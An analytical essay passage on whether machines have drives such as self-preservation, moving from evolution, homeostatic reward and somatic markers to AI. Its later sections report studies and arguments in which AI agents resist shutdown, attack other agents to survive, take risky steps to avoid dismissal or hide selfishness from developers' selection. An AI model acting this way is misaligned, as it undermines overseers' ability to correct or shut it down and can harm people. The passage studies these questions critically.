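Human values, such as the convoy commander's concern for his drivers' lives, have a long evolutionary history. Some critics of machine judgment argue that no machine had ancestors that went hungry, ran from predators or raised young, so perhaps nothing is good or bad for a machine, and it has nothing to weigh.

### What selection favours and what people want

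Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common if those who have it leave more descendants than those who don't. Suppose that 100 mice in a population of 1,000 freeze when a hawk flies over, while the other 900 run. Young mice do whatever their mothers did, and mothers that freeze raise 10 percent more young than mothers that run. After about 23 generations, half of the mice will freeze, even though no mouse changed its behaviour or wanted the population to change.

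The question of whether a machine could have a drive to evolve is confused, because individuals don't evolve. Evolution is a change in how common inherited traits are in a population. A mouse that runs from a hawk is only trying to get away, even though its drive to do so may affect which mice are alive in a hundred years.

Individuals want particular things that tended to lead to descendants in the past, such as food, safety, sex, status and the welfare of the children they already have. They don't generally have a drive to leave as many descendants as possible, although selection favours doing so. The things they want can stop leading to descendants when circumstances change. Hundreds of millions of people use contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. If men wanted descendants as much as they want sex, far more of them would try to donate to sperm banks.

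Selection doesn't favour survival for its own sake. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection can favour a trait that harms the animal that has it:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the acting animal loses, b is the number its relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For a parent and child or for full siblings, r is 1/2. If every life is worth the same number of offspring, a tendency to die saving three siblings can spread, because 3 × 1/2 is more than 1. But a mother runs into a burning house because she loves her children, not because she has done this calculation, and an adoptive mother might do the same for a child who shares none of her family's genes.

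### How a drive gives things a value

Hunger makes food worth having, and we can write down how much. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the quantities that a body has to keep steady, such as its temperature and blood sugar. Each has a set point, the level at which the body works best. They define the drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

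D = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In this formula h_i is the present level of quantity i, h_i* is its set point, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

If energy is the only need and its set point is 100, then with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance of the energy level from 100.

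| Change in energy | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 to 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is worth seven times as much to the hungry animal as to the one that is nearly full, and it leaves an animal that has already had enough worse off. If the hungry animal is also 60 points short of water, the meal's value falls from 700 to about 229, because thirst now makes up most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppressed another in this way, as when hunger reduced animals' interest in sex.

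The formula also makes animals cautious. At an energy level of 60, a certain gain of 10 is worth 700, while an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing is worth only 600 on average. Real animals do not always behave like this. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that juncos, small North American birds, preferred a fixed number of seeds when they were getting enough to live on, but gambled on a variable number when they weren't. For a bird that needs 20 points to survive the night, a certain 10 is useless. (Later experiments on other species have not always repeated this result.)

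An animal with such a drive doesn't need to know about death. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if the animal values sooner rewards more than later ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points over time. They simulated an agent that had no information that extremes were deadly. It started 30 units from its set point and at first moved up or down at random. Each step away counted as a punishment in the formula, so the agent learned to turn back, and in a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point.

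A drive combined with learning can produce a sort of foresight. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol learned within about a week to resist the cooling. When the signal came without the injection, their temperature rose above normal.

The brain cannot wait for digestion to find out how nourishing a meal is, so it estimates this from taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that sent the same water straight to their stomachs. Saccharin tastes rewarding although it contains no energy. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, very tasty food earns a bonus reward that doesn't depend on need, and the simulated eaters then settle above the set point. Taste usually indicates nourishment, just as wanting sex usually led to children, but people can now enjoy sweet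 food without the calories and sex without having children.

Their theory covers only bodily needs. It explains why a hungry driver would rather have lunch than a medal, but not how his commander should weigh the driver's life against the cargo. It also takes the set points as given, so the animal never has to decide what they should be, whereas much of human judgment is about deciding what to aim for.

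### Feelings as warnings

The neurologist Antonio Damasio claimed a larger role for the body in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. They kept their intelligence but had weak emotional reactions, and they managed their jobs, money and marriages badly. One of them drove to an appointment on an icy road, where he saw another driver brake in a panic and skid off. He calmly followed the correct procedure for ice and drove on. But when Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, he spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until Damasio told him to come on the second.

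Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. Through experience, a person comes to associate a feeling with the outcomes she expects from an option. When she considers the option again, this feeling, the somatic marker, discourages or encourages her, even if she isn't aware of it. The patient had no such feelings to make either date seem good enough, so he kept reasoning.

The main test is the Iowa gambling task. The player draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be or what the decks contain. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the payoffs, which for the first ten cards of each deck are:

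| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid decks A and B, and to sweat slightly before reaching for them, while they still could not explain what was wrong with those decks. Patients with the brain damage did not sweat beforehand, and they kept drawing from the bad decks even when they could say which ones were bad.

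Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The 1997 experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland repeated the game, asking 20 players those questions and another 20 more precise ones, such as how good each deck was and how much it would win or lose on average. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most players in the second group could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. If players already know which decks are good, no unconscious feeling is needed to explain their choices.

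Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis is about emotional signals and doesn't depend on players being ignorant of which decks are bad. Their best evidence was the patients, who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland explained the patients' choices differently. Deck B pays $100 several times before its first loss, so a player has to give up a choice that used to work, and people with this brain damage find that difficult in other games too. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy people. This is a serious problem for Damasio, because the shuffled game has the same losses and should require the same emotional signals. His group answered that people need an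 emotional signal to abandon an old choice, which may be true, but it makes the hypothesis much narrower.

Anticipatory sweating was only weakly related to good play. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating and performance, so differences in one account for about 5 percent of the differences in the other. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and they suspected that studies with negative results had gone unpublished. Chiu and colleagues found a problem for both sides in Maia and McClelland's data. Players who got the original questions drew from deck B 27 times in 100, slightly more than random picking would give. Neither their feelings nor their knowledge had put them off a deck that wins nine times out of ten but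 loses money overall.

Maia and McClelland (2005) claimed only that nothing observed so far required somatic markers, not that they had disproved them. The patients' careers were ruined whatever the right account of the card game is, so the dispute doesn't show that emotion is useless in decisions. But the game gives little support to the idea that a machine needs feelings to play it well. A program that took ten cards from each deck, averaged the results and then drew only from C and D would break even on the first 40 cards and win about $1,500 on the other 60. Damasio also allowed that the brain can sometimes skip the body and act as if the body had reacted. If so, what matters is that something marks the options as good or bad, and the program's averages do that, although they don't make the program want the money.

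### What fear and status cost

The patient on the icy road was safer without fear. Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Damasio and Bechara, found a similar advantage in a 2005 experiment. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Betting was worth $1.25 on average, so it was always the better choice. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 percent of rounds and finished with more money than healthy people, who bet in about 58 percent. Healthy people bet less partly because they tended to stop after a loss.

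Fear that looks excessive may still have served our ancestors well. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares it to a smoke detector, which people set to go off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. If running from a noise uses 200 calories, and being caught by a predator is as harmful as losing 20,000, an animal should run whenever the chance that a predator made the noise is above 1 in 100. Near that threshold, about 99 out of 100 escapes will be unnecessary.

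This reasoning depends on a false alarm doing little harm, but when a frightened guard fires at a harmless vehicle, other people die. Even people who only want to get away from danger can misjudge the harm of doing so. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year.

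Concern for status can do similar harm, since people who want others' respect will sometimes sacrifice other people's lives to get it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War* discusses two books by the war scholar Kenneth Payne, who found that American leaders made many decisions about Vietnam more to protect their standing than to defeat the enemy. In one memo, an official attributed 70 percent of the reason for escalating the war to avoiding humiliation, and the remaining 30 percent to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping its people live more freely. Some of that 70 percent could have been ordinary strategy rather than vanity, because a country whose allies doubt its promises may face more wars later, but a leader who feels humiliated is badly placed to judge how much.

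### Overconfidence in war games

Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested a related weakness in *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006). Their players led imaginary countries that could negotiate or fight over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, each player predicted their rank among the 200 players. Unbiased predictions would average about 100. Players who avoided war ranked themselves 75th on average, and those who launched unprovoked attacks ranked themselves 60th, so both groups were overconfident, the attackers more so. Players who predicted a better rank also tended to perform worse.

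Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Among men alone, or women alone, the testosterone in a player's saliva did not predict how well that player expected to do. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) did find that players with more testosterone were more aggressive. But men were also much more aggressive than women in that game, and men have far more testosterone, so the link does not show that testosterone caused the aggression.

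Professionals are overconfident too. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgments from about 1,900 military and civilian officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements that the officials thought were 90 percent likely to be true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

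Overconfidence may have evolved because it can be useful even when it is mistaken. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) used a computer model of competing states and found conditions in which overconfidence was an advantage. Biologists have suggested that it can make people more ambitious and persistent, and can help them bluff opponents into backing down. A trait that wins territory can spread even though it makes people's beliefs less accurate, so the survival of an evolved tendency is not enough to show that it is good judgment.

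A mind without drives might still be overconfident. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' estimates. Such short training should have had little effect if overconfidence came mainly from a deep need for success or status. Some of it may have a simpler cause, such as never having had to express one's doubts as a number.

### Whether a judge must have something to lose

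None of these costs would impress someone who thinks that drives make judgment possible in the first place. On that view, a guard who misjudges because he is afraid is at least judging, while a machine that gets the right answer is doing something else. The argument has three premises:

1. To judge a case is to decide which of its features matter, and only someone to whom something matters can do that.
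2. Things matter only to a being that can be harmed or die.
3. Machines cannot be harmed or die in the way that living things can.

If all three are true, no machine can judge.

The second premise is based mainly on the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he pointed out that a stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism must keep taking in material from outside or die. It exists only because of its own continual activity, so its existence is a concern to it from the start. Jonas denied that a torpedo steering towards a ship has any purpose of its own, even though it corrects its course, because the outcome doesn't matter to the torpedo.

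John Haugeland argued for the first premise in a 1979 essay on why computers have trouble with ordinary language. Understanding a story often means seeing why somebody would be ashamed or proud, and he thought this requires having a self-image to protect. He summed this up by saying that "computers don't give a damn". His later work emphasized commitment. A scientist who is committed to getting things right does not ignore a result that contradicts her theory, and is prepared to give up the theory even if she has spent her life on it. Cantwell Smith, who built on Haugeland, had this sort of commitment in mind when he said that nothing matters to present computers.

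The argument combines Haugeland and Smith's call for commitment to a standard with Jonas's link between concern and mortality. Someone could accept either idea without the other.

The first premise seems to conflict with how we choose judges. The law disqualifies a judge who has a stake in the result. In December 1998 the House of Lords set aside its own ruling that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, could face extradition, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody suggested he stood to gain anything, but his connection with a cause the case might advance was enough to disqualify him.

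A defender of the premise can answer that a judge should favour none of the parties but still care about deciding correctly, and that one who didn't care might as well toss a coin. This is a good answer for people, because a person who doesn't care will skip the last witness statement late on a Friday afternoon. But a machine reads the last statement as thoroughly as the first without caring whether it decides correctly. If caring is required because it makes people careful, something else may make a machine careful. If caring is required whatever its effects, the premise defines judgment as Smith did and leaves open whether a machine could decide hard cases well.

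People who give up their lives count against the second premise. In Auschwitz in 1941, the priest Maximilian Kolbe volunteered to die in place of a stranger who had cried out for his wife and children. Kolbe was not saving a relative, and he had no children. His own survival was plainly not what mattered most to him. The Strategy Bridge describes the same puzzle on a larger scale. Soldiers die for comrades who share very few of their genes, and scholars still disagree about how evolution produced this.

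Kolbe's case doesn't refute the premise, because he could be harmed and was. Jonas could say that only a being with a life of its own can learn what another's life is worth. But that is a claim about how concern for others begins, and Kolbe's case shows that such concern, even if it begins with having a life of one's own, can lead someone to give that life up. Jonas would need a further argument to show that concern can't begin in any other way.

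A being that cannot die is a better test. In the *Iliad*, Zeus is immortal, yet he weeps when his mortal son Sarpedon is about to be killed. The story makes sense, and Sarpedon's death clearly matters to Zeus. He is therefore a counterexample to the second premise if "harm" means injury or death, the sense that would exclude machines. One could reply that grief harms Zeus although it cannot kill him, but "harm" then means any setback to what someone cares about, and the premise means only that things matter to those who care about something. That is true but useless, because we would have to find out whether a machine cares about anything before we could say whether it can be harmed. Zeus is fictional, and a follower of Jonas may insist that we can imagine such a being only by giving him the feelings of a mortal father.

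The third premise has more support. A damaged computer doesn't suffer, and a technician can load a copy of its program into another one. Hossaini (2025) writes in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that even a bacterium gathers energy from its surroundings to maintain and reproduce itself, while present machines work towards goals that somebody else has assigned. Engineers might reduce this difference by building machines with bodily needs.

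An assigned goal can still matter to the one who holds it. Nobody chooses to be hungry, and the guard may have come to care about the people in the camp even though his commander assigned him to the barrier. The difference is that he took up the task as his own and could also reject it, as he does when he refuses to fire on the ambulance. Neither outward signs of this in a machine nor a formula would settle whether its goals matter to it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents had set points and drives, and one could calculate their rewards in a spreadsheet, but few people would say that anything was at stake for the spreadsheet. Deciding whether machines trained to pursue goals are any different requires examining those machines, some of which protect themselves in tests.

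Having something to lose is not enough for judgment, since bacteria can die but do not judge. What the judge stands to lose also matters. The guard's fear for his own life gives him a reason to fire at the ambulance, but he needs to care about the people inside to have a reason to wait.

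## Whether machines lack drives

A machine could come to protect itself in several ways, although many people assume that machines have no drive to survive or reproduce because they did not evolve. Its designers could build the behaviour in. The machine could work out that it won't finish its task if somebody wrecks it. It could imitate the people whose writing it learned from. Or companies could keep copying whichever systems last longest, so that selection begins to act on machines too.

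Design is the least mysterious source of drive-like behavior in machines. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low because an engineer wrote a rule for it. If an animal did this, we would call it hungry, but few people think the vacuum cleaner is hungry. People who say that machines lack drives can accept this example, because they mean that no machine will protect itself unless somebody arranges for it to.

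### Intelligence without a wish to live

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our own history, when clever primates gained status and had more offspring. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Because AI systems did not get goals from natural selection, as animals did, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

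Zador and LeCun point to other clever animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. If we had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance.

These examples make it hard to argue that every intelligent being wants power. They are much weaker evidence against a universal desire to survive, since orangutans and elephants try to stay alive. The argument from evolution shows that AI systems never needed a survival instinct, but they could still have acquired something like one, much as parrots pick up English from people without needing it.

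### Protecting itself to finish the task

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI would have a strong drive to preserve itself unless its designers took care to prevent this. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as staying in existence, because they help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

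Such tendencies are instrumental goals, although Omohundro called them drives. A robot ordered to clear a minefield has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear this, because it couldn't finish the job. It also has a reason to reproduce, because two robots would clear the field sooner than one. For the sake of the same goal, it would sacrifice itself if rolling onto the last mine were the quickest way to clear it.

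In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to establish how general this reasoning is. The world in their model has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. A goal assigns a reward to every state. They asked which actions are best for most goals.

For example, suppose a technician comes to switch off a robot. The robot can let him, and then it stays off for good. Or it can go into a hall that leads to three rooms and settle in any one of them permanently. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, all that matters is where it ends up. Let the rewards for the four possible endings be 9, 4, 2 and 1, in some order. If being off earns the 9, the robot should accept shutdown. But if we swap that 9 with the reward for any of the rooms, it should stay on:

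| Off | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Accepting shutdown is best in 6 of them and staying on is best in 18, although no assignment rewards survival for its own sake. With 999 rooms instead of three, shutdown would be best in one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then whichever state we pick, the best plan for most goals ends in a different one. Being switched off is one of those states.

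They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, when each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The average is over possible goals, and the fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. If every reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the power of being off is 1/2, because the robot has to accept that state's reward. In the hall it can choose the best of three rooms, which is worth 3/4 on average. However, more power is not always better, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

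The result about shutdown applies to an agent that sees its whole situation, finds the best possible plan and cares only about the long run. No real system is like that. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to many less perfect ways of choosing, as long as changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Another difficulty is that training uses reward to adjust a system's parameters, which need not make the system pursue reward. Turner himself has since criticised the 2019 paper for confusing reward's role in training with the system's goal.

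The word "most" is more problematic, because the theorem counts every assignment of rewards equally, as if developers chose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) illustrates the problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more swaps that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

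Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The theorem then implies that most goals favour going there. Similarly, if engineers gave the robot thirty kinds of "off" that differed only in the colour of a lamp, accepting shutdown would be best in ten cases out of eleven, but nobody would expect the lamps to make the robot more obedient.

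So we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a machine is to resist shutdown. But Thorstad's objections don't apply to Omohundro's reasoning about a particular machine. If the robot's only goal is a cleared minefield, a technician ready to switch it off is an obstacle. What the robot does about him depends on what else it values. As Thorstad points out, money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

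Language models have resisted shutdown in some tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains this as a side effect of training systems to pursue goals competently and then giving them tools and knowledge of their situation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a stronger claim: "They want to survive like we do." When a journalist for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he talked about intelligent agents that can create subgoals. That is Omohundro's argument, but it doesn't support "like we do", because most people who want to live don't want to only so that they can complete some task.

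### Agents that could starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such an instinct in models that had no task. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, by having language models control the agents. An agent used 1 unit of energy per turn to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 from each piece of food. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules in the instructions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

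The agents looked for food anyway. One running on GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 turns. With every model, the agents gathered two to three times as much when the program listed the coordinates of nearby objects as when it drew a text map. The agents also made long journeys more often than an agent moving at random would.

Masumori and Ikegami studied unrestricted reproduction with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, because growing populations were expensive to run. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially. Most agents reproduced soon after they reached 150 units, though some saved up much more first. The researchers suggest that this points to an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But reproducing was one of only six available actions, so an agent choosing at random would also have reproduced whenever it had enough units. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements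 with chance, but report no such comparison for reproduction.

They then put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials, they added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they ordered an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 turns, and warned it that the poison on the way would soon kill it. The table shows how often each model did what the column describes, in percent:

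| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) | Obeyed the order despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
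| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking, explaining that it needed energy to survive. When the path to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time, so the poison changed how several of them behaved.

Each entry probably comes from only six trials, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All eight models tested are now old.

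### A drive or a story

Masumori and Ikegami call these genuine survival instincts and think the models absorbed them from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They are probably right about the source, but it is less clear that the models absorbed an instinct.

Only GPT-4o put its own survival first in both experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked to stay alive in half of its trials but walked into the poison for treasure every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away but also usually refused the poison. If a single drive to survive explained the behavior in both experiments, the models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to die for treasure.

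Masumori and Ikegami take the extra sentence's effect on GPT-4o as a sign that the model's earlier attacks were more than strategic game-playing. That is a reasonable guess, since someone who wants to live has no reason to kill for a character in a game. But in the drive formula, the value of food depends on the animal's hunger, and these agents had 20 units of energy with or without the sentence. So if the sentence did change GPT-4o's behaviour, it did so without changing the agent's need.

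It is also unclear whose survival was at stake. The same model seems to have controlled both agents, so when one killed the other, only a character died, and GPT-4o neither lost nor gained anything, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown he kills for. The instructions encouraged this sort of performance by telling the agents that they could "die", listing their parent and descendants, and asking for their "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for killing and got similar results, but they report no version in which an agent without energy merely stops.

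Refusing the poison may not have been self-preservation. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far north through the poison as on the safe path, perhaps because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had good reason to avoid the poison.

Later work also connects such behaviour with training text. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), when agents had to compete to stay alive, 9 to 14 percent of their actions were attacks. When every agent survived but competed for mates, there were no attacks. The paper compares the training text to a "genetic memory" of human strategies. *The Energy Society* (2026) similarly describes language models as able to stand in for people because their training text contains so much human behaviour.

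A role can still be a lasting part of a model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes agents that took risky steps when their company's losses threatened them with dismissal, and links this behaviour to a self-preservation trait that researchers can trace in a model's internal numbers. If such a trait appears across many situations, it guides behaviour much as a drive does, and calling it a story understates it. The trait could still be a lasting tendency to play characters who want to live, and these experiments can't distinguish that from the model itself wanting to live.

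Whether a machine has drives or only plays a character that has them may not matter much to people near it. A model that convincingly plays a frightened guard and controls a real gun could shoot someone. The difference matters more to engineers, because they may be able to change a model's role with one sentence, which they could not do with an animal's hunger.

### Breeding, and going feral

Even if present models only imitate a drive to survive, competition might favour later ones that have one. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different systems, some do better than others,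 and developers carry features of the successful ones into the next generation. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI.

Dan Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it extends the influence of AI systems at people's expense, even if the systems have no selfish motive. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his co-authors count it as selfish when an AI helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because people then have less control over them.

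In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which made many breeds meek and obedient. Selfishness usually results from blind selection, where nobody chooses who reproduces. AI development is much closer to breeding. People decided to build GPT-5; it didn't arise from GPT-4 outcompeting its rivals and making altered copies of itself. Developers also try to weed out systems that deceive or grab power.

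The earlier mouse example shows how strong this reply is. Freezing spread because mice that froze raised 10 percent more young. But if a breeder removed one freezing mouse in every eleven before it could reproduce, the advantage would disappear, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. Removing more would make freezing rarer. Similarly, developers can prevent selfishness from spreading without catching every selfish system, provided they can recognise selfishness and want to remove it.

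An AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but the initial self-protection could instead come from Omohundro's reasoning, and a system that hid it would then survive selection. Boudry and Friederich don't claim to have ruled out this danger.

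People will not always want to remove dangerous drives from AI. Breeders made some dogs vicious on purpose, and Boudry and Friederich warn that an army could do the same with AI, so a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. Developers could also favour self-protection by accident. They want systems that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and a system that treats an off switch as an obstacle may finish more tasks.

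Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to make this worse, as each hands more decisions to whatever AI works best. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. Their comparison with aviation is also optimistic because everyone finds out about an airliner crash, whereas an assistant could become slightly harder to replace without anyone noticing.

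A system can outlast its rivals without wanting to. Boudry and Friederich joke that cocker spaniel genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The model did nothing to bring about its return, but OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days because users who were fond of it complained.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Blind selection could then make them fight to stay switched on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested how close this is. Small language models could reproduce and evolve, for instance by copying their own weights (their adjustable numbers) with random changes. Selection improved the models but also lowered their mutation rate. Unlike any organism, a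 language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, and its descendants would then stop changing. For large models, reproducing by teaching their offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible.

No present machine has inherited a need to live through evolution, and none of these experiments gives a reason to think that a model feels anything when its energy runs low. In that sense, machines lack the drives that animals have. But a machine that never evolved may still try to prevent its own destruction. If a machine at the barrier has orders to keep the road closed until morning, it has a reason to keep itself working until then. If it learned about war from soldiers' memoirs, it may also have learned how frightened men behave.

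## Whether to build drives into machines

Designers could choose how strongly a machine protects itself, rather than leave this to chance, and they could add other motives, such as something that works like guilt or a mother's care. Some researchers instead want an AI that has no aims of its own, or one that is unsure enough about our aims to let us switch it off.

### Self-preservation without fear

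Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that a robot should protect itself without fearing death. A robot that ignored its own safety would bump into things and miss repairs, which would waste money and lose whatever it had learned. But it doesn't need fear to avoid this. Fear helped our ancestors live long enough to raise children, whereas a robot can load a backup of its mind into a new body. A frightened robot might also refuse to do the right thing if doing so would destroy it.

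Fisher would have the robot add up the costs of each action:

total cost = κ₁ × harm to people's health + κ₂ × harm to their well-being + κ₃ × harm to the robot's mind

The first two terms cover everyone the action affects, and designers set the weights κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃. The robot may do anything that doesn't make things worse overall. Fisher decided against requiring it to make things better, because robots that always had to improve our lives would suffocate us with help.

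Suppose a human death counts as a loss of 1,000 and the destruction of the robot's mind as 50. Firing at the ambulance would kill the two people in it, a loss of 2,000. If the robot holds fire and they are attackers with a bomb, the bomb would kill them and five people in the camp, and destroy the robot, a loss of 7,050. If there is no bomb, holding fire loses nothing. The robot should fire if it thinks the chance of a bomb is above 2,000/7,050, or 28.4 percent. With no weight on its own survival, the threshold would be 28.6 percent, so this much self-preservation barely changes the decision. If the designers valued the robot's mind at 5,000, the threshold would fall to 16.7 percent, and the robot would kill more innocent crews.

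Both choices in this example carry some expected harm, so a rule against making things worse would forbid both. The robot has to pick the lesser harm, which fits Fisher's aim of letting it weigh one harm against another. But adding up harms has the well-known drawback that enough small ones can outweigh deaths. If delaying someone by an hour counts as 1, delaying 2,001 travellers counts as worse than killing the crew.

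Fisher himself doubts that engineers can guarantee such limits. He expects them to be soft, like people's inhibitions against killing, and warns that a software error could disable them or that an AI could reason its way around them. He thinks the most dangerous time would be the early years, when AIs are few and know they are vulnerable. One of his remedies is to run many robots as a single individual with shared experience, so that losing one body would matter no more than losing one bee matters to a hive.

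### A body to look after

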